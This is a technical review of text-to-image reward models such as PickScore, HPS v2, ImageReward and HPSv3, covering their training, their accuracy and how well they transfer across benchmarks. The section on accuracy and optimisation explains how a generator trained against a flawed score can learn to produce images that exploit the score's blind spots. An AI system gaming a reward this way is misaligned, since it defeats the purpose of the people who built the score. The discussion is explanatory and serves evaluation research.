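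Measurements of CLIP suggest that the common part is large. In *Mind the Gap*, the embeddings of different photo captions have a mean cosine similarity of 0.51. For embeddings of length one, this mean nearly equals the squared length of m, so the common part accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical text embedding. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower mean similarity, around 0.3 both among images and among captions. Subtracting the average from the embeddings reduced the mean similarity to zero. Both papers measured CLIP before any preference training, using captions from COCO, so the figure could be different for a fine-tuned reward model and users' own prompts.

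A large common part is very useful for preference training, although it doesn't help match texts to images because it doesn't favour one text over another for a given image. Every pair in which the better-made image won pushes the common term in the same direction, so PickScore could learn it from all 583,747 training examples. In contrast, what PickScore learns about the requirements of one prompt carries over only to prompts with similar content, and Pick-a-Pic has only about 16 examples per prompt. If people tend to favour the same qualities whatever the prompt, the model can learn that preference most easily through the common term.

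In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the data. They define the image-only part of any reward model as the image's average score over all prompts, which for a two-encoder model equals T · m · E_img(y). They argue that the two images in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style, faults and content at once, so a model can predict most choices from looks alone and never learn to check the content.

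To test for this, they reversed the comparison, giving the model one image and two texts, only one of which described the image correctly. The image-only part is the same for both texts and cancels, so a model cannot pass by recognising good-looking images. The questions came from eight sets of tests on composition, position and counting, and guessing would score 50%. The two reward models, HPS v2 and PickScore, had become better than plain CLIP at predicting preferences but worse at identifying the correct text. CLIP averaged 68.2%, HPS v2 66.3% and PickScore 63.8%. On a test of counting up to ten, CLIP scored 82.6% and PickScore 73.8%.

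The drop may have occurred because fine-tuning weakened the part of the embedding that distinguishes one prompt from another. The offsets between prompts may also have drifted, which would affect this test because it compares scores for different prompts. The preference loss doesn't prevent either problem. When Su and colleagues added pairs with one image and two texts to the training data of a newer reward model, the model improved on this test and predicted preferences at least as well.

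Other results show the shift towards aesthetics more directly. Wu and colleagues plotted their first preference score against CLIP score and found that the two rise together, but that theirs gives more weight to aesthetic quality and less to matching the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favors more attractive images than CLIP does, sometimes even when they match the prompt less faithfully. They also used each score to select one image out of a hundred. PickScore's selection had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's for 68.5% of prompts. It also had a higher CLIP score than the LAION aesthetic predictor's selection for 90.5% of prompts, so PickScore was clearly still using the prompt.

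If the common part, m, is a fixed direction, subtraction should remove it. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the same image with two versions of a prompt, one with a wanted quality added (such as "realistic") and one with an unwanted quality, and takes the difference. This removes whatever the two text embeddings share, including m. The paper uses the difference to train a generator, and reports that the subtraction cancels general biases of the reward model while keeping the preference named in the prompt.

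### The training recipes

Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H (also called ViT-H/14), a large open version of CLIP, for 4,000 steps with 128 examples per batch. They weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. The learning rate rose to 0.000003 over the first 500 steps and then declined steadily. They measured accuracy on the validation set every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

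Wu and colleagues used the same starting model, number of steps and batch size for HPS v2. In both cases, 4,000 batches of 128 come to 512,000 examples, less than one full pass through the training data. The main difference is that they froze some of the layers, keeping the weights in those layers fixed. They trained only the last 20 of the 32 layers in CLIP-H's image encoder and the last 11 of the 24 in its text encoder. Early layers tend to compute general features that are useful for many tasks, so researchers often freeze them when training data is limited.

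| | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | CLIP-H | CLIP-H | BLIP |
| Frozen layers | None mentioned | First 12 image layers, first 13 text layers | 70% of layers |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.0000033 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Choice of settings | No search | Search using the test set | Search using a validation set |

Wu and colleagues chose HPS v2's settings with an automatic search to maximize accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, then reported 83.3% accuracy on the same set. That figure is therefore somewhat inflated. The effect is probably small, because most settings they tried gave nearly the same accuracy. Learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0000075 all gave between 82.9% and 83.3%. Kirstain and colleagues did not search for settings, and suggest that a search might have improved PickScore.

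### Adding images made for other prompts

CLIP learned by comparing each text with every image in the batch. Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep some of this comparison in a second version of PickScore's loss. For each prompt, the softmax covered the two images in the pair and the in-batch negatives, which are all the images from the other examples in the batch. In a batch of 128 examples, each prompt has 254 negatives. Kirstain and colleagues expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little downside.

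With the extra images, accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. Accuracy is the share of people's choices that the model predicted correctly, with half a point for some ties. CLIP-H scored 60.8% without fine-tuning, so the drop removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The common term is one possible explanation. If training raises an attractive castle's score for every prompt, it also raises it for "a teapot", where the new loss counts the castle as a wrong answer. The original loss never makes that comparison, so training with it can raise the scores of attractive images for every prompt without penalty. Repeated prompts may also have hurt performance. When two examples in a batch have the same prompt, the new loss counts good images from one as wrong answers for the other. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show whether the second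 version was better at matching texts to images.

Su and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's ability to match texts and images, and succeeded without losing accuracy on preferences. Their added pairs keep the image fixed and change the text, so the image's general attractiveness is the same on both sides and is not penalised. The wrong texts are also close to the right ones, which makes them harder to reject than an image of a teapot for "a castle", which CLIP could already reject.

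### Where the preference is learned

Wu and colleagues varied the number of trainable layers in each encoder and measured accuracy on the HPD v2 test set.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP-H without fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| No image layers trained | 78.4% |
| Last 5 image layers trained | 82.3% |
| No text layers trained | 82.9% |
| Last 20 image and 11 text layers trained (HPS v2) | 83.3% |

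Freezing the text encoder lowers performance by 0.4 points, and freezing the image encoder lowers it by 4.9. This suggests that the model learns preferences mainly by changing how it represents images. Most of that change can happen late in the network, since training only the last 5 of the 32 image layers recovers four-fifths of the 4.9 points. Training more than about 15 image layers or 6 text layers changes the results by no more than 0.3 points, which is too little to rank the settings. Training 16 text layers did slightly better than the 11 that Wu and colleagues chose.

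The result for the version with the frozen image encoder is more surprising, because it gained 13 of the 18 points that full fine-tuning gained even though every image kept its original representation. Training the text encoder can only change the directions of the prompt embeddings. To favour attractive images in general, it would have to shift all of them towards the region where CLIP already places such images, which amounts to changing the common part m. The LAION aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP's unchanged image features, without the prompt, and it reaches 76.8% on this test set. This is close to the accuracy of the version with the frozen image encoder, which fits the idea that much of the gain is a general quality score, though the predictor uses a different version of CLIP and different training data.

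Fine-tuning either encoder alone can therefore produce most of the improvement, either by moving prompt embeddings towards those of good images or by moving the embeddings of good images towards those of their prompts. Only fine-tuning the image encoder can also add details that CLIP's embeddings did not capture, such as a malformed hand that did not affect which caption matched the picture. This may explain why fine-tuning the image encoder gains extra points.

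The HPD v2 test set probably makes the text encoder look less important than it is. Many of its pairs compare an image from a strong generator with one from a weak generator, and general quality is enough to decide those. On Pick-a-Pic, where the images are closer in quality, the same aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing. A similar experiment with frozen encoders on Pick-a-Pic could show that the prompt matters more.

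### ImageReward

CLIP encodes the prompt and the image separately and combines them only at the end, by multiplying their embeddings. A prompt about a horned cat produces the same embedding whatever the image shows, and the image encoder has to summarise the whole picture without access to the prompt. ImageReward combines the two earlier by using BLIP, whose text encoder has cross-attention. For each word, the network calculates how relevant each part of the image is and mixes in features from those parts. The representation of "horns" can therefore include features from the area around the cat's head. A small network then turns the combined features into the score.

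ImageReward has no separate text embedding to multiply with an image embedding, so the split into m and d(x) does not apply to it. Its score can still have an image-only part in the sense that Su and colleagues use, because it was trained on the same kind of pairs, which also reward scoring images by their looks. On their test with one image and two texts, ImageReward scored 68.5%, almost the same as CLIP. But it was fine-tuned from BLIP, not CLIP, so this comparison does not show whether fine-tuning made it better or worse at the task.

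Xu and colleagues found ImageReward harder to train because it quickly overfitted the training pairs and became worse at predicting choices about new images. They tried freezing different shares of its layers and searched for the best learning rate and batch size. The best version had 70% of its layers frozen.

The data probably contributed to the problem. ImageReward's training set has just over 8,000 prompts, and its pairs come from rankings of four to nine images, so one image can appear in as many as eight pairs. Even in a single pass through the data, the network can see the same image several times and memorise which images won. The learning rate was also about three times PickScore's, and the small final network started from random weights.

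To compare starting models, Xu and colleagues added a similar final network to CLIP and trained it in much the same way. On ImageReward's test set, the version built on BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and the one built on CLIP reached 63.0%. The BLIP version did as well with 1,000 training prompts as the CLIP version did with 8,000.

BLIP was already ahead of CLIP before any preference training, so its lead after training is not clear evidence that cross-attention helps. Using only the cosine similarity between text and image, BLIP scored 57.8% on the same test and CLIP 54.8%. The gap was 2.9 points before training and 2.2 points after it. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to BLIP's original training data, which its developers had improved by bootstrapping, using a model to write new captions and filter out bad ones.

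A larger CLIP trained on more data can match ImageReward. Wu and colleagues report that HPS v2 scores 65.7% on ImageReward's test set, slightly above ImageReward. HPS v2 had nearly five times as many training pairs, and its images came from a wider range of generators. Much larger vision-language models can also learn from pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, though whether they justify the extra compute is a separate question.

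## Checking the score against human choices

Developers test a reward model most directly by scoring image pairs they kept out of training and counting how often the image a person preferred gets the higher score. They also check whether the score ranks generators in the same order as people do, and whether it matches human choices in datasets that other groups collected.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

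Pick-a-Pic users could declare a tie, so Kirstain and colleagues gave partial credit when scoring predictions. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only the label or only the prediction is a tie, and nothing if it picks the wrong image. Two preference scores are almost never exactly equal, so each model needs a tie threshold, *t*. A prediction counts as a tie when the probabilities for the two images differ by less than *t*. With *t* = 0.1, 54% to 46% is a tie, and 56% to 44% is a win for the first image. Kirstain and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model on the validation set, then measured accuracy on the 500 test examples.

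| Judge | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| HPS (forerunner of HPS v2) | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H | 60.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| Random guessing | 56.8% |

Guessing scores more than 50% because always declaring a tie earns more than picking a winner at random. A random pick earns half a point on average, whatever the user chose. Declaring a tie earns half a point when there is a winner and a full point when there isn't. If 68 of the 500 test examples were ties, which is close to the share in the training set, always declaring a tie would score exactly 56.8%. The aesthetic predictor got the same score, which suggests that its best threshold turned every prediction into a tie. It may pick winners slightly better than chance, but not by enough to beat always declaring a tie.

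With 500 examples, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. PickScore's leads over ImageReward and CLIP-H are much larger than that, but its lead of 2.5 points over the experts could be due to chance. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore three times and got nearly the same accuracy each time, so the result depends little on the randomness in training, but it could still differ on another 500 examples.

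### What "superhuman" meant

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy superhuman in a limited sense. The experts saw the prompt and the two images but did not know what the user had in mind, and PickScore had no information about this either. The result therefore means that PickScore predicted a stranger's choice at least as well as another stranger could, not that it judges images better than the people who asked for them. The experts were also at a small disadvantage because they declared ties as they saw fit, while each model used a tie threshold tuned to the scoring rule.

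A model trained on thousands of people's choices has a further advantage over any one person. If people split 79 to 21 between two images, one person's choice matches another's only 67% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular image is right 79% of the time. The model can therefore outperform an individual without detecting anything in the images that a person would miss.

HPD v2's test set has ten rankings of every group of images. Wu and colleagues report that one person's ranking agreed with another's on 78.1% of pairs and with the average ranking on 85.0%. HPS v2 scored 83.3%, above the first figure and below the second.

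The fair comparison depends on whether HPS v2 had to predict individual choices or the average ranking. Wu and colleagues don't say directly, but it was apparently the average ranking. Apart from rounding, their results for each pair of generators are all multiples of 0.25 points, which is what 400 prompts with one label each would produce. Ten labels per prompt would allow much finer steps. HPS v2's 83.3% should therefore be compared with 85.0%, which means it did slightly worse than one person. Its score is also slightly inflated by the tuning on this test set.

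The same breakdown shows how much the overall accuracy depends on which generators the test includes. HPS v2 averages 92% accuracy on pairs that compare the weak generator GLIDE with another generator, but 75% on pairs from the four generators in its training set, which are closer in quality. Adding more GLIDE images to the test would raise the overall accuracy without any change to HPS v2.

### Agreement with rankings of generators

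A score that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank generators correctly, because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 70% of prompts, and a score matches their choice on 65% of pairs, with errors that favour neither generator. The score is then higher for A's image on 56% of prompts (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35). This understates A's lead, but over 1,000 prompts the score will almost certainly rank A first.

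Adding more prompts to the test does not average out errors that favour one generator. If the score is too high for images with attractive faces, for example, a generator that produces many such images will rank too high.

Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore's rankings against 14,000 user choices on the prompts in their test set. The images came from 45 systems, made by running four generators at various guidance scales. They computed an Elo rating for each system by treating every choice as a contest in which the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. They then replaced the users' choices with each scoring model's predictions and recomputed the ratings. Elo ratings depend on the order of the contests, so they repeated the calculation with 50 random orders.

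| Score | Correlation with users' Elo ratings |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.790 |
| HPS | 0.670 |
| ImageReward | 0.492 |
| CLIP-H | 0.313 |

PickScore clearly leads the other scores, but the test covers less variety than its 45 systems suggest. Many of the systems differ only in guidance scale, and users tend to like the vivid images that high guidance produces. A score that favors vivid images would do well here even if it could not correctly rank two unrelated generators.

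The comparison with FID on COCO captions has the same limitation. PickScore's correlation with the experts' win rates was 0.917, compared with −0.900 for FID. The exact values mean little because there were only nine systems and guidance had such a strong influence, but PickScore was clearly closer to people's judgement than FID.

The six-generator comparison by Xu and colleagues is a better test of this ability. For each of 100 user prompts, they picked the best of ten images from each generator and ranked the results themselves. ImageReward's average scores put all six generators in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 720 tries. When they ran ImageReward on images for COCO captions, DALL·E 2 moved from third place to first, and the correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.77. DALL·E 2 may be better at everyday scenes, and nobody ranked the COCO images by hand, so the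 change is not necessarily an error. A ranking of generators therefore holds only for the kind of prompt used to produce it.

### Transfer to other datasets

Wu and colleagues ran the main scores on both HPD v2's test set and ImageReward's, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | HPD v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPS | 77.6% | 61.2% |
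| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| CLIP-H | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| One person against another | 78.1% | 65.3% |

PickScore's accuracy is 17 points lower on ImageReward's test set than on HPD v2's, although it was trained on neither dataset. Most of the gap comes from the pairs, because ImageReward's images are closer in quality. Agreement between two people is also 13 points lower on ImageReward. PickScore's 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic is not directly comparable with its accuracy on either of the other test sets, because it includes half points for ties and random guessing would score 56.8%.

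The ranking of the models also changes between datasets. The aesthetic predictor, which does not read the prompt, does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic but beats ImageReward on HPD v2. ImageReward ranks fifth of the six models on HPD v2 but second on its own test set, whose annotators followed the same instructions as those who labeled its training data. HPS v2 is the only model that leads on a dataset it was not trained on, but it leads by only 0.6 points, and that dataset and HPS v2's training data both take prompts from DiffusionDB.

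An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the test set, the chance level and the rate at which people agree. The human agreement rates also need checking. Xu and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the annotators' majority choice only 53.9% of the time, less often than two annotators agreed with each other. A majority view should be easier to match than one person's, so this figure may reflect how they counted split votes, and it is a poor upper bound for model accuracy.

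The newer HPSv3 shows a similar pattern. In tests by *AutoRubric-T2I*, it scored 74.0% on its own test set and 67.3% on Pick-a-Pic's.

The worst transfer result is on images of Southeast Asian cultures. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested ImageReward, HPS v2 and two newer reward models on 500 pairs of human-rated images from the SEA-VL collection. The best of the four gave the higher score to the better-rated image in only 46.6% of pairs. That is no better than guessing, but it may not be evidence of cultural bias. The researchers paired images at random, so many pairs probably had different prompts, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. They also counted every difference in rating, however small.

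### Results on newer generators

The three founding models learned from images that now look dated, and newer benchmarks test whether they can still judge current ones. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests automatic judges of generated images. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, MJ-Bench has separate sets of pairs for prompt faithfulness, safety, image quality and social bias. Separate results can reveal a weakness that overall accuracy hides. *Omni-Reward* (2025) argues that benchmarks still lack a common way to test whether a reward model can apply a criterion stated in words. The founding models cannot apply such a criterion, since their only inputs are the prompt and the image.

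*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative results for the 2023 scores. Its text-to-image test has 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5. To find difficult pairs, the researchers had nine vision-language models judge each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner.

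| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity, no preference training | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 2023 preference score | 54.0% |
| HPS v2 | 2023 preference score | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 2023 preference score | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 preference score | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Vision-language model given instructions | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Vision-language model given instructions | 70.5% |
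| Gemini 3 Pro | Vision-language model given instructions | 74.4% |

ImageReward and HPS v2 are only a few points above guessing. PickScore does better, although HPS v2 beat it on both of the older test sets. PickScore also comes within two points of HPSv3, which has a much larger backbone and newer training data. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the gap between PickScore and HPSv3 could be due to chance.

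Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scores do badly because they were trained on images from earlier generators, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is plausible, but the benchmark is also harder in other ways. The researchers removed the easy pairs, and in 57.4% of the remaining pairs both images come from the same generator. Such pairs are difficult for every judge they examined in detail. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of them, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators. The drop from 83.3% on HPD v2 to 54.7% here therefore reflects both the age of the scores and the difficulty of the benchmark, and the old scores probably do better on an ordinary sample of new images.

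Human agreement on this benchmark is 95.3%, partly because the researchers discarded the pairs on which people disagreed, so it isn't comparable with the 78.1% on HPD v2 either. Discarding those pairs makes the labels more reliable, and it means that differences in taste explain little of the gap between 58.6% and 100%.

Several reward models from 2026 do much better. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.0% for a model that first writes criteria suited to the prompt and then scores both images against them. Arena reports that its reward model, trained on its users' votes, is more than nine points ahead of the next best model that scores images one at a time. If the next best is HPSv3, at 60.2%, Arena's model scores more than 69%.

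### Accuracy and optimisation

A more accurate judge is better at choosing among ordinary images. Hu and colleagues had seven vision-language models judge eight images per prompt and pick the best one. A judge's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the images it picked had a correlation above 0.8. When GPT-5 was the judge, the FLUX generator's score on a separate test of complex prompts rose from 73% to 79%.

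Rare errors in a score barely affect its accuracy, but they affect the outcome more when the score is used to choose from more images. Suppose a score has a blind spot that ranks one image in a thousand above all the others, whatever its real quality. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an image, so the blind spot can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring image of eight will end up with one of these images 0.8% of the time, rising to 63% for the highest-scoring of a thousand. Training a generator against the score can raise the rate further, because the generator can learn to produce such images for every prompt.

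HPD v2's test set contains a hint of this problem. One of its generators, VQGAN+CLIP, adjusts each picture over 500 steps to raise its similarity to the prompt as measured by CLIP, the model from which HPS v2 was fine-tuned. Another, VQ-Diffusion, does not work this way. Wu and colleagues found that people agree about equally often when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with VQGAN+CLIP (81.9%) and with VQ-Diffusion (82.4%). HPS v2 was right on 90.3% of the pairs with VQ-Diffusion but only 70.5% of those with VQGAN+CLIP, though neither generator was in its training set. When the choice was between VQGAN+CLIP and VQ-Diffusion, it was right 51.5% of the time.

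HPS v2 seems to have inherited some of the CLIP errors that VQGAN+CLIP exploits. The evidence is not conclusive, because FuseDream also optimises its images against CLIP, yet HPS v2 does well on most pairs with FuseDream.

Training the generator can also make a judge less accurate, even without reward hacking. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used two automatic judges to decide whether images showed what the prompt asked for, and had people check the results. For images selected from the original generator, the judges marked 68.8% correct and people marked 69.8%. For images from the generator after reinforcement learning, the judges marked 66.8% correct and people marked 79.1%. The judges undercounted correct images after training, which is the opposite of what happens in reward hacking. Checking the judges only on the original generator would not have revealed this problem. The close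 match on the original generator was also partly luck, since the judges passed some wrong images and failed some right ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

*AutoRubric-T2I* reports both the accuracy of a preference score, HPSv3, and the results of training a generator with it. HPSv3 had the highest accuracy of any model tested on HPSv3's own data. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward, the generator's result on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a test of prompt faithfulness, fell from 61.0% to 58.8%. Its result on TIIF, another test of how well images follow instructions, rose from 65.3% to 68.8%.

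## Choosing between a two-encoder model and a larger vision-language model

The most accurate judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are vision-language models, but PickScore comes within two points of HPSv3, which has about seven times as many parameters. Whether a larger backbone is worth the extra computation depends on what information CLIP fails to capture and on how researchers get a score from the larger model.

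### What CLIP leaves out

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 60 English words, and cuts off the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a version of CLIP on 22,000 images, each with a real caption and an altered one. The captions averaged 150 words. For 43% of the images, the alteration came after the cut-off, so both captions got the same score. One-sentence prompts like those in HPD v2 fit within the limit, but long prompts often exceed it.

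The image encoder also loses detail. PickScore and HPS v2 shrink every picture to 224 × 224 pixels and divide it into 256 patches. Shrinking a picture 1,024 pixels square discards about 95% of its pixels, and a hand 100 pixels wide becomes 22 pixels wide, or about one and a half patches. The encoder then condenses all the patches into one embedding. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) argues that using a single embedding limits how well CLIP captures any one region of a picture. It also argues that CLIP's original training makes texts compete for each image, which strengthens the dominant attribute and suppresses others that are also present.

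CLIP is also poor at word order and relations. "A black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" contain the same words, and a batch of training captions rarely includes two that differ only in arrangement, so training did little to teach CLIP the difference. Su and colleagues measured this weakness with their test of one image and two texts, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Same things, rearranged | Swapped attributes | Position |
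|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 71.9% | 48.9% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| HPS v2 | 54.2% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 83.9% | 52.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 83.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% |

PickScore and HPS v2 perform at chance when judging whether one object is above or beside another. ImageReward, which uses cross-attention, does much better than they do on swapped attributes but hardly better on position. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers nearly all of the position questions correctly.

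### Memory, speed and gradients

CLIP's main advantage is that it is small. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists PickScore at 986 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 2 GB, compared with 54 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model. The difference matters most in training, when the same machines also have to run the generator.

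To score 24 images generated from one prompt, a two-encoder model needs to encode the prompt only once. A vision-language model processes the prompt and image together, through many more layers.

Some training methods need the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. With CLIP, this takes one backward pass through the image encoder. A large vision-language model can also provide gradients, but computing them requires keeping the intermediate results of far more layers in memory. A model that generates its verdict as text provides no direct gradient, because choosing a word is a discrete step. Methods that need only the score can use any of these models.

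### Conditioning CLIP on an aspect

The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, keeps CLIP-H but compresses the image later. It uses cross-attention to combine the features of every image patch with those of every word in the prompt.

The model also takes a condition, a list of words representing the aspect to judge. For aesthetics the list includes "light", "color" and "clarity", and for detail it includes "face", "hands" and "texture". The model computes how relevant each word of the prompt is to the condition and masks the words below a threshold, so the image patches attend only to the rest. The score is the product of the combined features and a summary of the whole prompt, so it still depends on the prompt even if the mask removes every word.

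The researchers trained several versions on MHP, whose annotators judged each pair on four aspects.

| Version | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's design | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| With cross-attention | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| With cross-attention and mask (MPS) | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| A separate MPS for each aspect | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |

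Cross-attention raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points with the same data and starting model, which gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a single embedding. The jump from 58.8% to 85.2% on detail is less informative because, without the mask, the model has no input for the aspect, so one score has to predict four different sets of choices. The separately trained versions are a fairer comparison. MPS scores 8.4 points higher than they do on detail, so learning all the aspects together evidently helps.

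MPS does not clearly transfer better than the simpler scores. In the tests reported in *HPSv3*, it beats PickScore on the ImageReward and HPD v2 test sets but scores lower on HPDv3 (64.3% against 65.6%). It also keeps CLIP's text encoder, so it has the same limit on prompt length.

### A scalar head on a vision-language model

A vision-language model converts the image into tokens and processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt. Its last layer normally predicts the next word. To make a reward model, researchers replace that layer with a small network, called a head, that turns the final token's features into one number. They then train it with the same Bradley-Terry loss as PickScore.

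HPSv3 adds such a head to Qwen2-VL-7B and trains all the weights on images resized to 448 × 448 pixels. It also changes the loss to account for unreliable labels. The head outputs a mean and standard deviation for each image's score, and the predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the two images' score distributions.

If image A scores two points higher than image B and the scores have no uncertainty, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. This uncertainty lowers the loss from 2.13 to about 1.30 when the annotator unexpectedly picks B, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.32 when the annotator picks A. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns high uncertainty only to images whose labels are hard to predict.

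To find out how much the backbone and the loss each contribute, the researchers trained other versions on the same data.

| Backbone and loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, uncertainty-aware | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary ranking loss | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, uncertainty-aware (HPSv3) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

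The new loss adds between 0.1 and 2.2 points. The backbone matters more, but the advantage comes from the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which has several times as many parameters as CLIP-H. The smaller vision-language model is less accurate than CLIP on three of the four test sets, so switching to a vision-language model does not by itself raise accuracy. The larger model's gain is also greatest on HPDv3, HPSv3's own test set. HPSv3's lead over PickScore on Pick-a-Pic is uncertain, because *AutoRubric-T2I* measured an accuracy for HPSv3 there that is below PickScore's.

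Preference training can also weaken the visual understanding that makes a larger backbone attractive. On Su and colleagues' tests of composition, position and counting, HPSv3 averages 76.5%, 12.9 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but HPSv3's own paper names the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two versions. They saw the same kind of loss, however, when they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training only the last four layers, or only small added matrices (LoRA), preserved slightly more visual understanding but made preference predictions worse. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model didn't help either.

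Zhou and colleagues address a different weakness with LLaVA-Reward, which adds a head to the 4.2-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-vision. In such models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens. The image comes before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect how the model represents the image. They therefore added cross-attention to the head so that the final token's features can draw on the original image features again. They froze the image encoder and language model and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each aspect. LoRA reached 91.1% accuracy at detecting image faults, compared with 86.3% for full fine-tuning, which took 15 hours longer.

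They also tried a score that allows circular preferences. Each image gets two numbers instead of one, and the lead of image A over image B is

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Giving each image two numbers, treated as the coordinates of an arrow, allows a model to represent cyclic preferences. If three images have arrows of equal length at 120 degrees to one another, the first image beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Accuracy on prompt faithfulness was 66.2% with this method, against 65.6% with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. Zhou and colleagues consider the ordinary loss the more general choice because the gain is small and the two numbers don't provide a single reward to maximize.

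On MJ-Bench, LLaVA-Reward's lead over PickScore is modest except on safety. With ties excluded, LLaVA-Reward scored 66.2% on prompt faithfulness and 91.2% on image faults, compared with 64.6% and 89.6% for PickScore. On safety, LLaVA-Reward scored 92.1% and PickScore 42.2%. Zhou and colleagues had trained LLaVA-Reward's safety adapter on images labelled safe or unsafe, which PickScore never received, so this gap is weak evidence about the backbones. When Chen and colleagues used open vision-language models as judges, small scoring models beat them on prompt faithfulness and image quality.

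### The probability of "yes"

A vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can get a score from it without adding a scoring head. They ask the model whether the picture is a good image of the prompt and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This works even before preference training, and Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way.

Fine-tuning the model's "yes" probabilities on preference pairs preserved most of its visual understanding, but the model was about two points less accurate at predicting preferences than a version with a reward head. The loss function may have contributed to this gap. It puts the difference between two "yes" probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. Because that difference can't exceed 1, the predicted preference can't exceed 73%, even for a pair on which everybody agrees.

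*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two images using the probability that its reward model answers "yes" when asked whether a new image is better than a reference image. The model also receives the prompt and a list of criteria. To find good references, *RewardDance* generates up to 16 images per prompt and uses the reward model to pick the best through pairwise comparisons.

They trained generators with three versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and people checked how fully the images showed what 240 prompts described. FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8 out of 100 when trained with the head, 71.6 with the probability of "yes" for a single image, and 73.0 with the comparison to a reference. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6, in the same order. These small gains are compatible with the lower preference accuracy that Su and colleagues found, because people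 here judged only prompt faithfulness, where preserving the model's visual understanding should help most.

Wu, Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model.

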